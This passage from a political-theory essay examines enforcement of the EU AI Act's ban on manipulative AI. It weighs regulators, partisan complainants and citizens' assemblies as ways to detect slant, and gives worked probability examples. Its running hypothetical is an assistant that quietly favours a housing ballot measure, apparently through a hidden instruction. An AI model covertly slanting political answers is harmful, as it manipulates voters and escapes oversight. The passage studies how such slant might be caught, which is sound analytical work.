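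But the ban has little history of enforcement. It has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. No authority seems to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(a) in the four months since. Some countries were also slow to name a national contact point, which was due by August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list in March 2026.

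The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the ban, notes the lack of practical experience. Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices. The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025 and analysed about 30% of them more closely. Roughly two-thirds of those, or about 760, were relevant to the bans. Political disinformation, mostly deepfakes, was among the problems the Commission marked for further monitoring.

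Those incidents came from a database that relies mainly on press coverage. An assistant that quietly favoured a ballot measure would never have appeared in it. If the Commission uses such records to decide whether the ban leaves gaps, it will miss influence that nobody noticed.

### Proxies with views of their own

Someone who can officially declare an answer slanted gains some power over what millions of people read, and may use it to promote their own opinions. This worry is realistic, since the American order against "woke AI" gave only one side's ideas as its example of ideology. A regulator could also do harm less openly, by investigating only slants against the governing party. Each investigation might be sound, but firms would still learn which slants were safe to keep.

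Pettit wants impartial, qualified people to hold such posts, under transparent procedures that define their task and subject them to checks. He opposes electing them because elections could give them, like judges, motives that conflict with the job. He would also divide power among many bodies, so that people who distrust one can turn to another.

However, it is hard to find someone impartial about apartment buildings, and partisans have a better reason to look for slant. *Political Parties and Republican Democracy* argues that theorists in Pettit's tradition have been too wary of political parties, which are essential to contestation as well as to elections. Opponents of the housing measure would probably have tested Ana's assistant more thoroughly than any official would, because they stood to lose the vote.

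The opponents' complaint can still be informative if the authority allows for their motive. Lupia and McCubbins observe that everyone who reports on an agency could lie but not everyone has a motive to, and that people can sometimes learn even from likely liars. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is slanted toward the measure, and expects opponents to complain 90% of the time if it is and 60% of the time if it isn't. Their complaint should raise its estimate only to 60%. If a penalty for false claims cut the chance of a complaint about an unslanted assistant from 60% to 15%, the same complaint would raise the estimate to about 86%.

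A complaint from supporters of the measure would be even more persuasive, because they would rarely report a slant that helped them. If they would report one 20% of the time when it existed and 1% of the time when it didn't, a report should make the authority about 95% sure the slant existed.

Who complains matters much less when others can repeat the test. If the opponents publish their prompts, the model version and every answer, the firm and the supporters can run the test again. An authority can then accept reports of slant from partisans without letting them decide what counts as slant. Germany's surveillance board is a model for how to decide, because its opposition members had a motive to catch the government and the other members had a motive to check their claims.

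Citizens' assemblies, another of Pettit's proxies, could judge such cases without professional partisans. The town might draw 50 residents by lot to decide whether the firm had a case to answer. If opinion were evenly split, about one in five such panels would have at least 30 members from the same side, so the organisers would need to balance the membership. Some of the 50 would also have used the assistant before the vote, and might judge its fairness using opinions it had given them.

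It also matters what a proxy can order. An authority that can only make the firm reveal a hidden instruction has much less opportunity to impose its own view of housing than one that can dictate the assistant's answer. The high threshold for harm in Article 5(1)(a) leaves Ana without a remedy, but it also offers some protection by making it difficult for a government to fine a firm because its assistant made a good case for the opposition.
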